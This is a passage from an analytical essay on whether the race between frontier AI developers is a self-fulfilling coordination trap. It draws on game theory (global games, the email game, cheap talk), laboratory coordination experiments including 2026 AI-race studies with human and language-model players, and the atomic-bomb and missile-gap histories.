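Above that limit, several equilibria exist for some values of the public estimate. On a scale where expectations matter over a range one unit wide, a public error of 0.1 allows several equilibria once the private error exceeds about 0.035. So the public estimate can have nearly three times the error of each player's own estimate and still make expectations decisive again.

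Much of what AI developers know about the danger is public, such as published evaluations and reports of accidents. Each developer also has private test results, but if these are rough, the single cutoff may not exist. A speech that calls the race unstoppable contains no information about r, so rational developers would ignore it in a game with one equilibrium. If there are two equilibria, they can use the speech to coordinate on one, as drivers use a custom to decide which side of the road to take. A good public evaluation of the danger could therefore make empty talk about inevitability more influential.

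Public news about the danger has a disproportionate effect even where there is only one equilibrium. If an official report makes the risk look smaller, a developer with much better private data may hardly revise its own estimate. But it will expect its rival's private data to show a slightly lower risk than its own, and so expect the rival to be more inclined to race. Morris and Shin call this extra effect a publicity multiplier, and use it to explain why financial markets appear to overreact when central bankers say things that are already obvious.

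These models assume that people know how reliable their information is, which is doubtful for AI risk. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023) finds that vague information and information of uncertain quality have different effects. When the quality is uncertain, more players choose whichever action has a constant payoff. In a bank run, that would favour the cautious choice of withdrawing money. The finding gives little guidance on AI competition, where neither choice has a constant payoff, since a developer that paces itself can still suffer a catastrophe caused by its rival.

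### Common knowledge

A published estimate has this power because everybody knows that everybody has seen it. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Common knowledge therefore requires higher-order beliefs, which are beliefs about other people's beliefs, to be right at every level.

In *Rational Ritual*, the political scientist Michael Chwe (2001) gives an everyday example. Two colleagues are at opposite ends of a crowded bus when a friend on the pavement shouts to them to come for a drink. Both hear the shout and want to go, but each would get off only if the other does. One sees the other look up but can't tell whether the other has seen him, so he stays on the bus.

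Ariel Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed that adding levels of knowledge doesn't necessarily help. His game can be recast for two developers. Suppose r is either 0.1, so that racing is dominant, or 0.18, so that each developer will pace if it is at least 65% confident that the other will. Only developer A learns which. If r is 0.18, A's computer automatically sends a message to B's, B's computer sends back a confirmation, A's computer confirms that, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the first loss ends the exchange. Each developer can see how many messages its own computer has sent.

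If r is 0.1, A races and sends nothing. If B receives nothing, it concludes that r is probably 0.1, so it races too. With the starting odds of 51 to 49 in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, B would be 99% sure. Now suppose A has sent one message and heard nothing back. Either the message was lost, which had a 1% chance, or it arrived and the reply was lost, which had a 0.99% chance. A therefore thinks it slightly more likely than not that B received nothing and is racing. A needs to be 65% confident that B will pace, so it races.

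B reasons the same way about its first confirmation, A about its second message, and so on. The developers race even after a hundred confirmations, although by then each knows that r is 0.18, knows that the other knows it, and has many further levels of such knowledge. If r = 0.18 were common knowledge, mutual pacing would be an equilibrium.

This happens only when the danger is within a certain range. Missing levels of knowledge do harm where racing is risk dominant, which in the worked example means r below 0.20. If the higher value of r were 0.30, a developer would need only a one-in-seven chance that its rival was pacing for pacing to be the better choice, and one successful message could be enough.

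Private agreements among rivals have the same weakness, even though no executive reasons through a hundred levels of belief. Suppose that companies A, B and C will each pace only if both of the others do, and that every pair has secretly promised to. A doesn't know that B and C have promised each other. For all A knows, B might expect C to race, and would then race itself despite its promise to A. Each company has the same doubt about the other two, so all three can break their promises even though none of them lied. *Faulty Communication* reports that Rubinstein's conclusion holds for more than two players who meet publicly but never as a full group.

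In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a trusted mediator informs both players in the same way, so neither has to wonder whether its own last message arrived. The players can then coordinate on the riskier and more rewarding choice without common knowledge, as long as messages rarely fail.

Some evidence from outside game theory suggests that making a message public adds to its influence. Chwe, in *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge*, describes a radio soap opera that seemed to influence villagers only when they heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings, where each knew that the others were listening. Chwe also finds that companies pay more per viewer to advertise on popular television shows when they sell products that people want partly because others will have them. But popular shows could attract those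 companies for other reasons, so the prices are only suggestive evidence.

Making an agreement public doesn't make anyone want to keep it. At r = 0.1, common knowledge of the payoffs only makes each developer more certain that its rival will race. *Common Knowledge and Interactive Behaviors* (2000), a survey of the theory, concludes that common knowledge is essential for solving coordination problems but can do harm when interests conflict.

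### Fear of the few who would always race

A developer may know how dangerous the technology is and still not know what its rival wants. Thomas Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) examines whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into a war. Each has a slight reason to strike first, perhaps because the other might attack by mistake. Each then has to consider that the other may attack out of fear of being struck, and that the other may fear the same of it, so a small initial probability of attack can grow.

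*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two countries that each decide whether to build new weapons. Each knows what it would give up to build, in money or other goals, but not what the other would give up. If only one country builds, it gains a little and the other loses a lot. Nearly all possible governments would rather that neither side built, but a few would give up so little by building that they would build regardless.

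Suppose that governments' costs of building arms are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a government gains 0.01 by building alone and loses 1.25 if it is caught unarmed. Only the 1% of governments with costs below 0.01 would always build. But a government that faces a 1% chance of meeting one of them will build if its own cost is below 0.0224. The chance of meeting an armed opponent is then at least 2.24%, so governments with costs up to 0.038 will build too, followed by those with costs up to 0.057. Fourteen rounds of this reasoning lead every government to build, although 99% of them would have preferred mutual restraint.

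The contagion needs enough governments at every level of reluctance. It reaches everyone if, for every cost c, the share of governments whose cost of arming is below c is at least c divided by the loss from being caught unarmed. If too few governments need only a little persuading, the contagion stops early and most countries stay unarmed.

The fear also has to be mutual. Baliga and Sjöström find that the contagion can't start if everyone knows that one country has a high cost of building. Its opponent then has no reason to fear it, and the country itself has little reason to worry that its opponent is afraid. This gives a developer a reason to prove that it would rather pace, even if it can't tell what its rival prefers.

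The same kind of unravelling can happen among many actors. Suppose everyone knows that 10% of developers always race, 20% will pace only if at least 95% of all developers pace, 30% only if at least 75% do, and 40% only if at least 50% do. Then 90% of developers would pace if everyone else did.

| Developers who race | Most that can still be pacing |
|---|---|
| The 10% who always race | 90% |
| Also the 20% who require 95% | 70% |
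| Also the 30% who require 75% | 40% |
| Also the 40% who require 50% | 0% |

Everybody races. An observer could easily conclude that the whole industry was determined to race, when only a tenth of it was.

If the first 10% of developers are verifiably pacing, every condition can be met and all can pace. But if the remaining 90% still expect each other to race, they will race, because 10% is too few to satisfy any of them. They therefore also need a public reason to move together. A smaller change would also prevent most of the damage. If the 30% who require 75% accepted 70%, the unravelling would stop with 70% of developers pacing.

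If the first 10% of the industry would in fact pace, but everyone else believes they will race no matter what, that false belief makes the other 90% race. The 10% may then race too, which would seem to confirm the belief.

### When talk calms and when it provokes

The easiest remedy would be for rivals to tell each other they plan to hold back. The game theorist Robert Aumann objected that such talk means little in a stag hunt. Whatever a government plans to do, it wants its rival to hold back, so even an aggressive government would claim to be peaceful.

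Baliga and Sjöström found a way around this. Before deciding whether to build, each country publicly calls itself a dove or a hawk. The message isn't binding and doesn't directly affect either country's payoff. Normal governments, which are reluctant to build, call themselves doves and mean it. Very tough governments also call themselves doves, to catch the others unarmed. Fairly tough governments, which mostly want to do whatever the other side does, call themselves hawks. If both countries send hawkish messages, neither builds. If one sends a hawkish message and the other a dovish one, both build. If both send dovish messages, only very tough governments build.

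Fairly tough governments have a reason to be honest, because sending a hawkish message removes their doubt about what the other side will do next. Their honesty also protects the doves. Fear of the few governments that always build could spread to everyone else only through the fairly tough, who have now identified themselves. A normal government that hears "dove" knows that it is probably dealing with another normal one. If governments that always build are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to nearly zero.

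There is also still an equilibrium in which the countries ignore all messages and race. Talk can't help in a prisoner's dilemma. It also can't help when the underlying fear is of accidents, as in Schelling's model, because a promise not to attack doesn't repair a faulty radar.

Public statements by third parties can make conflict more likely. In Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), a well-connected hawk in country A wants his own government to be aggressive and the other government to be peaceful. He knows his government's true preferences but can only make a public statement. Each government is more inclined to be aggressive if it expects the other to be, as in the coordination range of the worked example.

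The hawk makes a provocative statement only when his government is a waverer, one that would have stayed peaceful but would turn aggressive out of fear. Country B understands this and prepares for a fight, so country A does too. When the hawk says nothing, B learns that A's government isn't a waverer. Since waverers would have been peaceful, B then has more reason for suspicion than if the hawk didn't exist. Both governments are worse off because of him, whether or not he speaks.

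A well-connected dove has no such power in this situation. Everyone knows that he would call for peace whatever his government was like, so they learn nothing from his words. He has influence only if aggression by one side makes the other back down. In that case, a peace rally by him makes his own government more peaceful and the opposing government more aggressive.

The effect of a hawk's statement depends on what people think he knows. Someone who plainly doesn't know what his government or company intends tells rivals little by saying that the race is on. An adviser or investor with inside knowledge could do real damage with the same words. A hawk who misjudges his own government may provoke the other side while his own stays peaceful, which is the result he wants least.

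The two governments might try to agree to ignore the provocateur. But even a government planning to be aggressive would want the other to stay calm, so neither could trust the other's offer. Leaders may also lose support at home if they look weak. When Baliga and Sjöström add a large enough political reward for reacting to a provocation, an aggressive response becomes the only equilibrium, and no agreement to stay calm would hold.

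## Laboratory experiments: can groups leave a bad equilibrium?

In a laboratory, experimenters set the payoffs, so they know which game people are playing. If the players of a coordination game end up in an equilibrium that all of them dislike, their expectations of each other must be part of the reason. Economists have produced such equilibria many times, mostly with students playing for a few dollars, and have tried several ways of getting the players out.

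### Large groups and weak links

The classic experiment in which groups failed to coordinate is van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Crawford's *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (1991) describes the design. In groups of 14 to 16, undergraduates at Texas A&M University each chose an effort level from 1 to 7, without talking. Each unit of effort cost a student 10 cents, and everyone received 60 cents plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest effort in the group. Each student therefore earned $1.30 if all chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. After each round, students learned the lowest effort and chose again. A typical two-hour session could pay a student from about $6 to $35.

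Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and all the students would have preferred everyone to choose 7. Within ten rounds, 72% of them had dropped to 1.

A student choosing between 7 and 1 earns 60 cents more from 7 if all the others choose 7, and 60 cents less if even one of them chooses 1. So 7 is worthwhile only if there is at least an even chance that all the others will choose it. In a pair, that requires 50% confidence that the other person will choose 7, while in a group of 15 it requires about 95% confidence in each of the other 14, if they choose independently. Crawford points out that such beliefs confirm themselves, because people who think high effort is a bad bet in a large group avoid it, which makes it a bad bet.

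The students did understand the game. When van Huyck and colleagues made effort free, 96% were choosing 7 by the fifth round. When they restored the cost, 84% dropped to 1 within five rounds. The students had apparently learned little about each other from cooperating almost perfectly, probably because it had cost them nothing.

Small groups did much better. In pairs that stayed together, 90% of the students reached 7 within seven rounds, although pairs that changed every round showed no clear trend. Di Girolamo (2015) compared groups of three and six in a similar game and also found that the smaller ones coordinated more easily. A handful of frontier developers who have watched each other for years are more like a fixed pair than like 15 students. But the relevant group is every actor that could spoil a pause on its own, which may include governments and companies well behind the leaders.

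In a second set of experiments, the payoffs depended on the group's median effort instead of its minimum. Nearly all of these groups, which usually had nine members, settled on the first round's median. AI competition partly resembles both games. One careless developer could cause a catastrophe, as in the minimum game, but the pressure to keep up with the market comes more from what the typical competitor does, as in the median game. An inevitability belief would have its most lasting effect in the median game, because groups there stay near their starting point.

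But persistence doesn't prove that a group is trapped by its history. Al-Ubaydli notes that a group of very risk-averse players would choose the safe option in every round, whatever had happened before. Similarly, the people who found frontier AI companies may be unusually keen to race, in which case they would race again even after a fresh start.

### Promises made before and after the decision

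Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, let players send messages announcing their intentions. In one of their games, the safe choice paid 800 points whatever the other player did. The risky choice paid 1,000 if both players made it and nothing otherwise, so it was the better bet only for a player who was more than 80% sure the other would make it too. In the second half of the sessions, according to Charness (1998), *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, no pair reached the better outcome without messages, compared with 53% of pairs when one player could send a message and 90% when both could.

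This was an easy test of whether talk helps, because a player who planned to play safe gained nothing by lying. Aumann objected that even an aggressive player would promise to cooperate, but this applies only when a player who doesn't cooperate gains from the other's cooperation. In the worked example, a developer that is going to race does better if its rival paces, so it has a reason to lie.

Clark, Kay and Sefton, whose results Charness also reports, changed the payoffs to create this temptation. Both players could send messages, and 81% of the messages promised the risky choice, but players made that choice only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. When both players had promised, they took the risk only half the time, compared with 96% when the same researchers repeated Cooper and colleagues' game.

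Charness got a very different result from a game with the same temptation. His students in Barcelona earned 70 pesetas each if both played safe and 90 each if both took the risk. If only one took the risk, the safe player got 80 and the other got 50, 10 or nothing, depending on the version. The students played ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners and took home about $10 on average. Without messages, 35% of choices were risky. When one student in each pair could first send a written message, 315 of 330 messages promised the risky choice. Senders kept the promise 94% of the time, and receivers trusted it equally often. The size of the risk made little difference, even though the confidence a player needed that their partner would also take it rose from two-thirds to seven-eighths.

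Aumann's argument failed for Charness's students but held up better for Clark's. Charness could only guess why. Two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, a handwritten promise may be more credible than one sent by computer, or his students may have trusted each other more.

Charness then changed only the order of events, so that senders had to choose their action before writing their message. All 36 students who played this version knew this. Most messages (82%) still promised the risky choice, but players now made that choice only 52% of the time after such a promise. Of the six groups, two cooperated almost always, two soon stopped cooperating almost entirely, and two remained mixed. Charness found no statistically significant difference between these results and those without messages.

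The difference makes sense because a sender who promises first and expects to be believed does best by keeping the promise, while a sender who has already decided to play safe can gain only by misleading the receiver. A developer resembles the first sender if it promises restraint before ordering its chips and scheduling its next training run, and the second if it promises afterwards. Charness's students knew which kind of sender they faced, but AI companies often have to guess.

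Charness also tested written messages in a prisoner's dilemma. Although 79% of messages promised cooperation, 90% of choices were defections, and both players cooperated in only 2 of 90 pairings. Richer communication can work better in such games. Charness cites 1970s work by Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee in which face-to-face discussion increased contributions to a public good. But a one-line promise had almost no effect when the payoffs favored breaking it, though it nearly determined the outcome when they didn't. If AI developers keep promising to slow down together and never do, that would be some evidence that racing is their dominant choice, but not strong evidence, since promises made too late can also fail in a stag hunt.

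### Getting out again

A group that already has a bad history is closer to the situation the inevitability belief describes. In *A change would do you good*, Brandts and Cooper (2006) first had groups play a weak-link game for low rewards. The game was like van Huyck and colleagues' minimum game but presented as work in a company. Most groups got stuck at low effort. The experimenters then increased the reward for coordinating, and effort rose. Large increases in the reward worked no better than small ones, and effort barely fell when the experimenters later cut the reward.

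If the money itself had raised effort, a larger increase should have raised it more. The increase seems instead to have given everyone a reason to expect the others to raise theirs at that moment, and the higher effort then sustained itself. If the AI race also depends on expectations, a modest, temporary penalty for racing could have a lasting effect.

It is also hard to reconcile with the behavior of the Texas A&M students, who dropped to the lowest effort level as soon as effort cost them money again. One likely reason is that high effort always carried a risk in Brandts and Cooper's game, so choosing it showed a willingness to rely on the others. The Texas A&M students had cooperated when high effort was free, so their cooperation didn't show that willingness. If that is the explanation, years of cooperation that requires little sacrifice from AI companies, such as joint statements and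 shared safety research, may be weak evidence of how they would behave once pacing required a large one.

In *It's What You Say, Not What You Pay* (2007), the same two economists gave each group a manager who could raise bonuses or send messages. Messages worked better, especially when the manager asked for a specific effort level and explained that everyone would gain from it. AI developers have no common manager, although a government could try to act as one.

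A group may also change without instruction from above if enough of its members insist. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues repeatedly paired members of online groups of 20 to 30 people and paid them when they gave the same name to a photograph. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the experimenters began insisting on a different one. Minorities of about a quarter of the group overturned the convention, and smaller ones failed.

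The 25% figure is specific to that game and can't be assumed to hold for the AI race. Both names paid the same, and a player who met enough of the confederates earned more by switching. In the minimum game, by contrast, 14 committed students out of 15 couldn't have raised the group's minimum if the other student chose 1. Whether a few companies that pace could change the behaviour of the rest depends on how much a company loses by pacing while others race, and the naming experiment had no equivalent of that loss.

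The price of taking part can also shape expectations. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993) auctioned the right to play a coordination game. Someone who pays a high price must expect to earn more than that, so the players can rule out equilibria that pay less than the price. AI companies spend enormous sums to compete at the frontier, so rivals can infer that they expect large returns. But if everyone assumes that the returns go to whoever is first, the same inference makes a race look more likely.

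### Private estimates and unknown thresholds

The theory of global games predicts that only one equilibrium remains when players' information contains small private errors, while shared information can allow several. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), by Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels, is the best-known test of this prediction. Players chose between a safe payoff and joining a speculative attack, which paid off only if enough others joined. In some sessions all the players saw the same number describing the state of the economy, and in others each saw a slightly different estimate.

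In both cases most players used a cutoff, much as the theory predicts. Shared information didn't make their behaviour noticeably harder to predict, but it did make them somewhat more willing to join the attack, which was the more rewarding choice if enough players joined. This is modest evidence against the idea that mood or rhetoric determines the outcome when information is public. But nobody in the experiment was trying to persuade the players that an attack was inevitable.

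*An Experimental Study of Uncertainty in Coordination Games* compares private uncertainty about the payoffs with uncertainty about the number of players, and finds that uncertainty about the number of players influenced behaviour more. Theorists of the AI race mostly worry about uncertainty over payoffs, but a developer that suspects there are secret projects is also unsure how many competitors it has.

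Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied a different kind of uncertainty in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). Groups of ten decided how much money to contribute towards avoiding a catastrophe that would cost all of them. When the players knew exactly how much the group had to contribute, most groups avoided the catastrophe. When they knew only that the amount lay within a wide range, groups almost always failed. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made little difference.

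When the threshold is known, the players face a coordination game, because anyone who withholds their share while the others contribute brings on the disaster. If it could lie anywhere in a wide range, each contribution lowers the chance of disaster only slightly, so each player gains by keeping the money, as in a prisoner's dilemma. AI competition looks closer to the second case, since nobody knows at what capability level AI becomes uncontrollable. Developers could still agree on a measurable red line, but crossing it would not in itself be dangerous, so they would be tempted to go a little beyond it.

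### A race with AI companies as the characters

Two research groups have recently framed experiments as an AI race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing one competitor. In every round, each company chose either Safe, which moved it forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

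A company that won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out its earnings from the race. The chance of this was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe. The rules imply the following average payoffs for players who stick to one choice throughout a nine-round race, the expected length:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe |
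|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

At 10%, Unsafe is dominant. At 60% and 90%, these simplified games are stag hunts. For Safe to be the better choice, a player needs 68% confidence that the rival will be Safe when the level is 60%, and only 3% confidence when it is 90%. Theory would therefore predict much safer play at 90% than at 60%, but people chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels, and 64% of the time at 10%.

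This null result came from the comparison that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. Their other preregistered prediction, that people's general appetite for risk would affect their choices, also failed. But real players could switch between rounds, which weakens the case for reading the game as a stag hunt. Someone who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds against a rival who never did would win the whole prize with at most a 10% risk of a setback. That strategy would earn about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for staying Safe. Choosing Unsafe occasionally was profitable at every risk level, which may be why the level mattered so little.

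Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. In one of their regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled if the opponent had just done so. This is what we would expect if races are self-fulfilling, but the evidence is fragile. In the regression they had planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the link is weaker and narrowly misses statistical significance. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker still. It applies mainly when both players have just chosen Safe, and it reaches significance in only one of the two fullest regressions.

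Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't compare them with people developing the same technology alone. A setback hurt only the company that suffered it, so nobody could reason that the catastrophe would happen anyway if the rival raced. After the race, a survey asked participants whether they had expected their competitor to play Safe or Unsafe, but the published analysis doesn't use the answers. Researchers could easily tell some pairs beforehand that most earlier pairs had raced. If those pairs then raced more than pairs who were told nothing, the difference would directly show the effect of the belief.

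Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33% and people at 56%. Most models used a narrow range of strategies, while GPT-5.4-nano and the human players varied more widely. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), whose games include stag hunts, also reports differences between model providers and generations.

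Such results probably don't apply to companies. Pham and colleagues tested one small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its understanding of the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. In another test, when they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with arbitrary letters, play depended on which letter stood for which word. They didn't run the full test of understanding on the newer models, so we don't know how much of those models' play was strategy. The results may matter more if companies ever let AI systems negotiate or make competitive decisions for them.

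### Students and billion-dollar companies

The researchers set the payoffs in all these experiments, but people disagree about what the payoffs are in AI competition. The results can therefore show how people behave in a stag hunt, but not whether AI developers are in one.

The stakes are about a billion times larger for AI companies than for the students in these experiments, and it isn't obvious whether that makes coordination easier or harder. A company with more to lose from a catastrophe has more reason to slow down, but it also has more to lose by slowing down alone. Students answer only to themselves, while a chief executive who wants to slow down may have to convince investors and a board, and employees can leave for a competitor. But companies can also meet, write contracts, inspect each other and remember who broke a promise, which are advantages most of the students didn't have.

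The most worrying difference is how much a failed attempt could set a developer back. Fixed pairs reached the best outcome partly because either student could try a high effort, lose a few cents when the other didn't follow, and try again a minute later. A developer that slows down and finds that nobody has followed may lose its best researchers and its place among the leading developers, and be unable to try again.

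## Historical cases: weapons races begun on mistaken beliefs about a rival

Weapons programmes have the high stakes that laboratory experiments lack, and archives opened decades later often show both what a government feared and what its rival was doing. In *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield (2022) uses two of these programmes to warn people who work on AI. He argues that the United States twice raced against a rival that wasn't racing, first to build the atomic bomb and then to build long-range missiles, and that the main effect both times was to bring dangerous weapons into the world sooner.

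In these cases, people believed that a rival was already racing, which is only one of the things "it's inevitable" can mean. When a country arms against an imaginary programme, its belief becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy only if the rival responds by racing too. Otherwise the belief remains false.

### The German atomic bomb

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilárd feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first. German chemists had recently split the uranium atom, and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. That August, Szilárd helped write a letter warning President Roosevelt, and Albert Einstein signed it.

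Belfield gives the letter too much credit by treating it as the start of the Manhattan Project. At first it led only to a small advisory committee. Roosevelt approved a serious programme in October 1941, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible. The British scientists feared Germany too, so Belfield is right about the motive. In its peak year the project cost 0.4% of American GDP.

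Germany considered a similar effort and decided against it in June 1942. According to Belfield, the physicists and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, expected a bomb to take three or four years, which was too long to affect the war, and other arms factories needed the materials and workers. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist, also couldn't guarantee that a chain reaction wouldn't set fire to the atmosphere. Germany kept only a small reactor project. Its physicists seem to have thought they were ahead of everyone else, and the news of Hiroshima astonished them. The contrast with the United States, which feared a rival and rushed to build a bomb, fits the claim that belief matters, but the United States was also much richer, and nobody was bombing its factories.

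American officials appear to have stopped thinking of Germany as the target long before the scientists did. In May 1943, officials discussed Germany as a first target and apparently rejected it. David Hawkins, the historian of the Los Alamos laboratory, told a researcher whose article IEER published that the scientists knew nothing about this. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat recalls hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

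Rotblat had joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. As the work dragged on, he reasoned that if the Americans needed this long, the Germans were unlikely to finish first. When it became clear late in 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Joseph Rotblat (1908-2005)*, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

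Belfield quotes the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, who says that officials kept Rotblat quiet by threatening to deport him. Rotblat instead says that the intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a file of allegations that he planned to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Officially, he left because he was worried about his wife in Poland. On either account, his colleagues didn't hear his argument when it might have influenced them.

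According to CERN Courier, the fear of a German bomb was already fading at Los Alamos in 1944, and it was common knowledge there that Japan lacked the resources to make one, but few people asked whether to continue. The reason for continuing that Rotblat heard most often was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Some colleagues thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work. This account rests on Rotblat's memory after forty years, and he disapproved of the people he was describing, but curiosity and fear for one's career are believable motives.

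This is a problem for the claim that belief causes the race. Biggs's test is whether the outcome would change if the belief did. At Los Alamos the belief did change, and work continued up to the first bomb test in July 1945. But this result applies only to 1944 and 1945, when the government had already built the factories and was still at war with Japan. In 1941 the bomb was only an unproven idea, and fear of Germany was probably the best argument for spending a fortune on it. Belfield thinks that without that fear the bomb might have come a decade later. Nobody can check that figure, but it is hard to imagine Congress paying for such a gamble in peacetime.

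Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew. A commenter on his essay argued that a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that even an uncertain threat justified the project. The same reasoning holds in the game models if coming second is bad enough.

### Missing bombers and missing missiles

Between 1954 and 1957, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range bombers. Part of the evidence came from a Moscow air show in July 1955, where observers counted a surprising number of new heavy bombers, probably because the same planes flew past twice. Belfield says the United States responded by building up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers, while the Soviets had only 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and built only 93 in total.

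He oversimplifies the case. The Soviets had a few Tu-95 bombers, which could reach the United States, and the U.S. Air Force had ordered many of its bombers during the Korean War, before the scare. American spy planes began photographing Soviet airfields in 1956 and estimates of the Soviet bomber force fell, but by then the worry had shifted to missiles.

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American intelligence thought that the missile programme might be on a "crash" basis. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that mass production had begun, and analysts at the CIA accepted this as fact, according to Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a declassified CIA history. They compare the official projections, which the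 agencies agreed in February 1960, with the numbers that later analysis established:

| Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual number | Intelligence agencies' projection | Air Force's projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The analysts assumed that the Soviets would deploy their first ICBM, the SS-6, widely because they kept testing it. But other evidence cast doubt on this. A panel of experts had expected 20 to 30 more tests by July 1959, but by late August the Soviets had carried out only 15. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to half a million construction workers, but nobody could find them.

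The CIA found this baffling, while the Air Force concluded that American intelligence was missing the evidence. In September 1961, when the other agencies cut their estimate drastically, Air Force intelligence still thought the Soviets had about 50 launchers. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) gives four reasons for the Air Force's view, including that such an aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial missile force. The belief was hard to correct because the Air Force took the lack of missiles as proof of good concealment. British analysts, who saw much the same raw intelligence but made different assumptions, were closer to the truth about Soviet ICBMs.

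Public debate added another error. Greg Thielmann, a former intelligence official, points out in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that people mostly compared the missiles the Soviets could build with those the United States planned to build. The Pentagon didn't begin to estimate what the Soviets probably would build until January 1960. Khrushchev encouraged the mistake. He told his son that the number of missiles wasn't so important as long as Americans believed in Soviet power.

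Belfield writes that the Soviets decided against an ICBM build-up in 1958, and that an estimate of June 1961 found that they had only four missiles. The declassified records support neither statement as he puts it. The June estimate put the number of launchers at 50 to 100 for mid-1961, though the Army and Navy thought there were only "a few". In September the intelligence agencies lowered the figure to between 10 and 25 in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published. They inferred that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of the cumbersome SS-6 missiles while hurrying to develop a better one. They still thought that Moscow wanted several hundred ICBMs, and it already had some 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of targets in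 Europe. The Americans had therefore misjudged the speed of a real Soviet ICBM programme.

The United States was never behind. Its first ICBM became operational in September 1959, about four months before the first Soviet one. Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in January 1961, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he soon found the missile gap was in America's favour. On a White House tape featured in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, McNamara calls the gap a myth that did great harm, and President Kennedy jokes that he himself helped spread it.

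Belfield acknowledges, in reply to a reader, that the Americans didn't slow their build-up when they learned the truth. President Eisenhower had thought that 20 to 40 long-range missiles on land would be enough. Kennedy's science adviser suggested about ten times as many, and the head of Strategic Air Command wanted 10,000. McNamara settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles, a figure one Pentagon adviser later described as a round number. By 1967 the United States had all 1,000 launchers in place, plus 656 on submarines.

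In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech of September 1967, McNamara said that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case". He believed that the Soviets were not seeking the ability to destroy America's nuclear forces in a first strike. But he called the question "in a sense" irrelevant, because the United States would keep its ability to retaliate whatever they intended. On that reasoning, maintaining a huge force had become a dominant choice, so better news about Soviet intentions could no longer change it. Other motives also contributed. Thielmann notes that the Air Force stood to gain from high estimates of Soviet strength and that the Democrats used them to win votes. McNamara always insisted that the Air Force had made its estimates in good faith.

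Belief in the missile gap may still have contributed to the continued build-up, because the correction reached people slowly. The new evidence came from spies and satellites, so the government kept most of it secret. In February 1961, when reporters asked Kennedy about the gap, he said it was too early to judge. Many members of Congress still believed in the gap when they demanded a large missile force.

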